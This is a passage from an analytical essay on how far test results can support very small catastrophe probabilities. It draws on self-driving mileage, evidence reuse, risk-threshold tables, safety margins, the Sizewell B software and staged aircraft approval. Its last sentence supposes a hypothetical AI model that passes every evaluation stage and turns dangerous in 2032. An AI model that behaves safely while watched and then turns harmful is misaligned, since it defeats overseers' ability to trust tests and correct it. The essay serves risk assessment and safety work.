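Zhao and colleagues also consider cars that have driven safely in City A and are about to move to City B, which may be more dangerous. After 69 million safe miles in A, an assessor who is 99 per cent sure that B is no more dangerous needs another 19 million in B to make the same claim there. An assessor who is 80 per cent sure needs 170 million. Beyond a certain point, more safe miles in A increase the number needed in B, because such a good record suggests that A may be unusually easy and that B may therefore be worse.

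For a catastrophe estimate, the test worlds correspond to City A and the real world to City B, where the cars haven't driven yet. Setting the miles in B to zero in Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest confidence that tests alone can support. If the assessor is 80 per cent sure that B is no worse than A, her worst-case confidence in the claim about B can't exceed 78 per cent, however far the cars drive in A. If she is 99 per cent sure, the limit is about 99 per cent.

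Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the idea to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. They assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult conditions are rarer in summer. In their example, 1,000 safe winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and additional winter evidence adds less and less. The figure of 120 depends on the numbers they chose, but the method lets assessors give old evidence partial weight instead of counting it in full or ignoring it.

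Anyone who uses a pass to support a very small probability has to believe that reality is no harder for the estimator than the test worlds were. Defenders who treat failures as refutations have to believe that reality is at least as hard. Nobody can be confident of both unless reality is almost exactly as hard as the tests. Someone who considers a failure damning because real data are messier than simulated data should expect passes to carry over poorly.

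### Decisions that need less assurance

Few decisions require a guarantee that a probability of 1 in a million is right. Choosing between two estimators, for example, requires only a reason to expect one to do better. Suppose estimator A passes in 95 per cent of test worlds and estimator B in 50 per cent. If there is any chance that the real catastrophe resembles the tested worlds, and no reason to prefer either estimator if it does not, A is the better choice. But if A would be 20 percentage points less likely than B to be accurate in unfamiliar worlds, it is the better choice only when the chance of resemblance exceeds 31 per cent. Such fragility is a real possibility. In the experiments on LaLonde's data, simulations did worse than random choice at finding the least biased method.

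Deciding whether a risk is below a threshold requires more, and how much more depends on the threshold. For an estimator that gives 1 in a million, the table shows how much doubt about it a decision-maker can tolerate before the total risk, by Ord's formula, exceeds the threshold.

| Highest acceptable risk | Doubt allowed if the risk is 1 in 1,000 when the estimator is wrong | Doubt allowed if harm is certain when it is wrong |
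|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Any | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 0.0009% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

If the risk is 1 in 1,000 when the estimator is wrong, a 1 per cent chance that it is wrong is acceptable for a limit of 1 in 10,000 but slightly too high for a limit of 1 in 100,000. The reader who puts the chance of a hidden defect at 17 per cent could use the estimator only for the weakest limit.

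A decision-maker can also leave a safety margin, such as by blocking any action with an estimated risk above 1 in a million when the acceptable risk is 1 in 10,000. This hundredfold margin would cover most of the errors in the importance-sampling estimates for GPT-2, which were usually within a factor of about 15 of the truth. It would be far too small for the exponential flood formula in the heavier-tailed world, where the typical estimate was 170,000 times too low.

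An estimator that can only add caution needs less assurance. Suppose a guardrail blocks some actions that people would otherwise have allowed and never approves one they would have blocked. A defective estimator would then block some useful actions, but it wouldn't create new danger unless people relaxed their other precautions because of it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends acting on rough probabilities when the stakes are very high. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and delaying a decision is also a choice. These are good reasons to let a rough estimate trigger a precaution, but much weaker reasons to let it justify removing one.

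Sometimes engineers can redesign a system so that a weaker reliability claim is enough. Regulators of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England originally wanted its protection software to fail less than once in 10,000 uses, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. As Bishop and colleagues recount, a review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. The regulators accepted that figure, and later tests supported it.

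Another option is to approve only a limited period of use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that before a new type of aircraft carries passengers, regulators need enough confidence in its safety for perhaps the first six months and the few aircraft then flying, rather than for its whole working life. Those months provide evidence for the next six. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) calculates that if an assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence that a system has no dangerous faults, one year of safe operation gives at least a 94 per cent chance of five more safe years with a fleet of the same size. If the fleet grows steadily, the period shrinks to about a year and a half, because more vehicles reach the same total amount of operation sooner.

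The method assumes that neither the system nor its surroundings change, and that one mishap would be bad enough to notice but mild enough that people could still respond. It could suit an AI system whose failures start small, but it would give no protection against Hilton's hypothetical model that turns dangerous in 2032, because that model would pass every stage before then.
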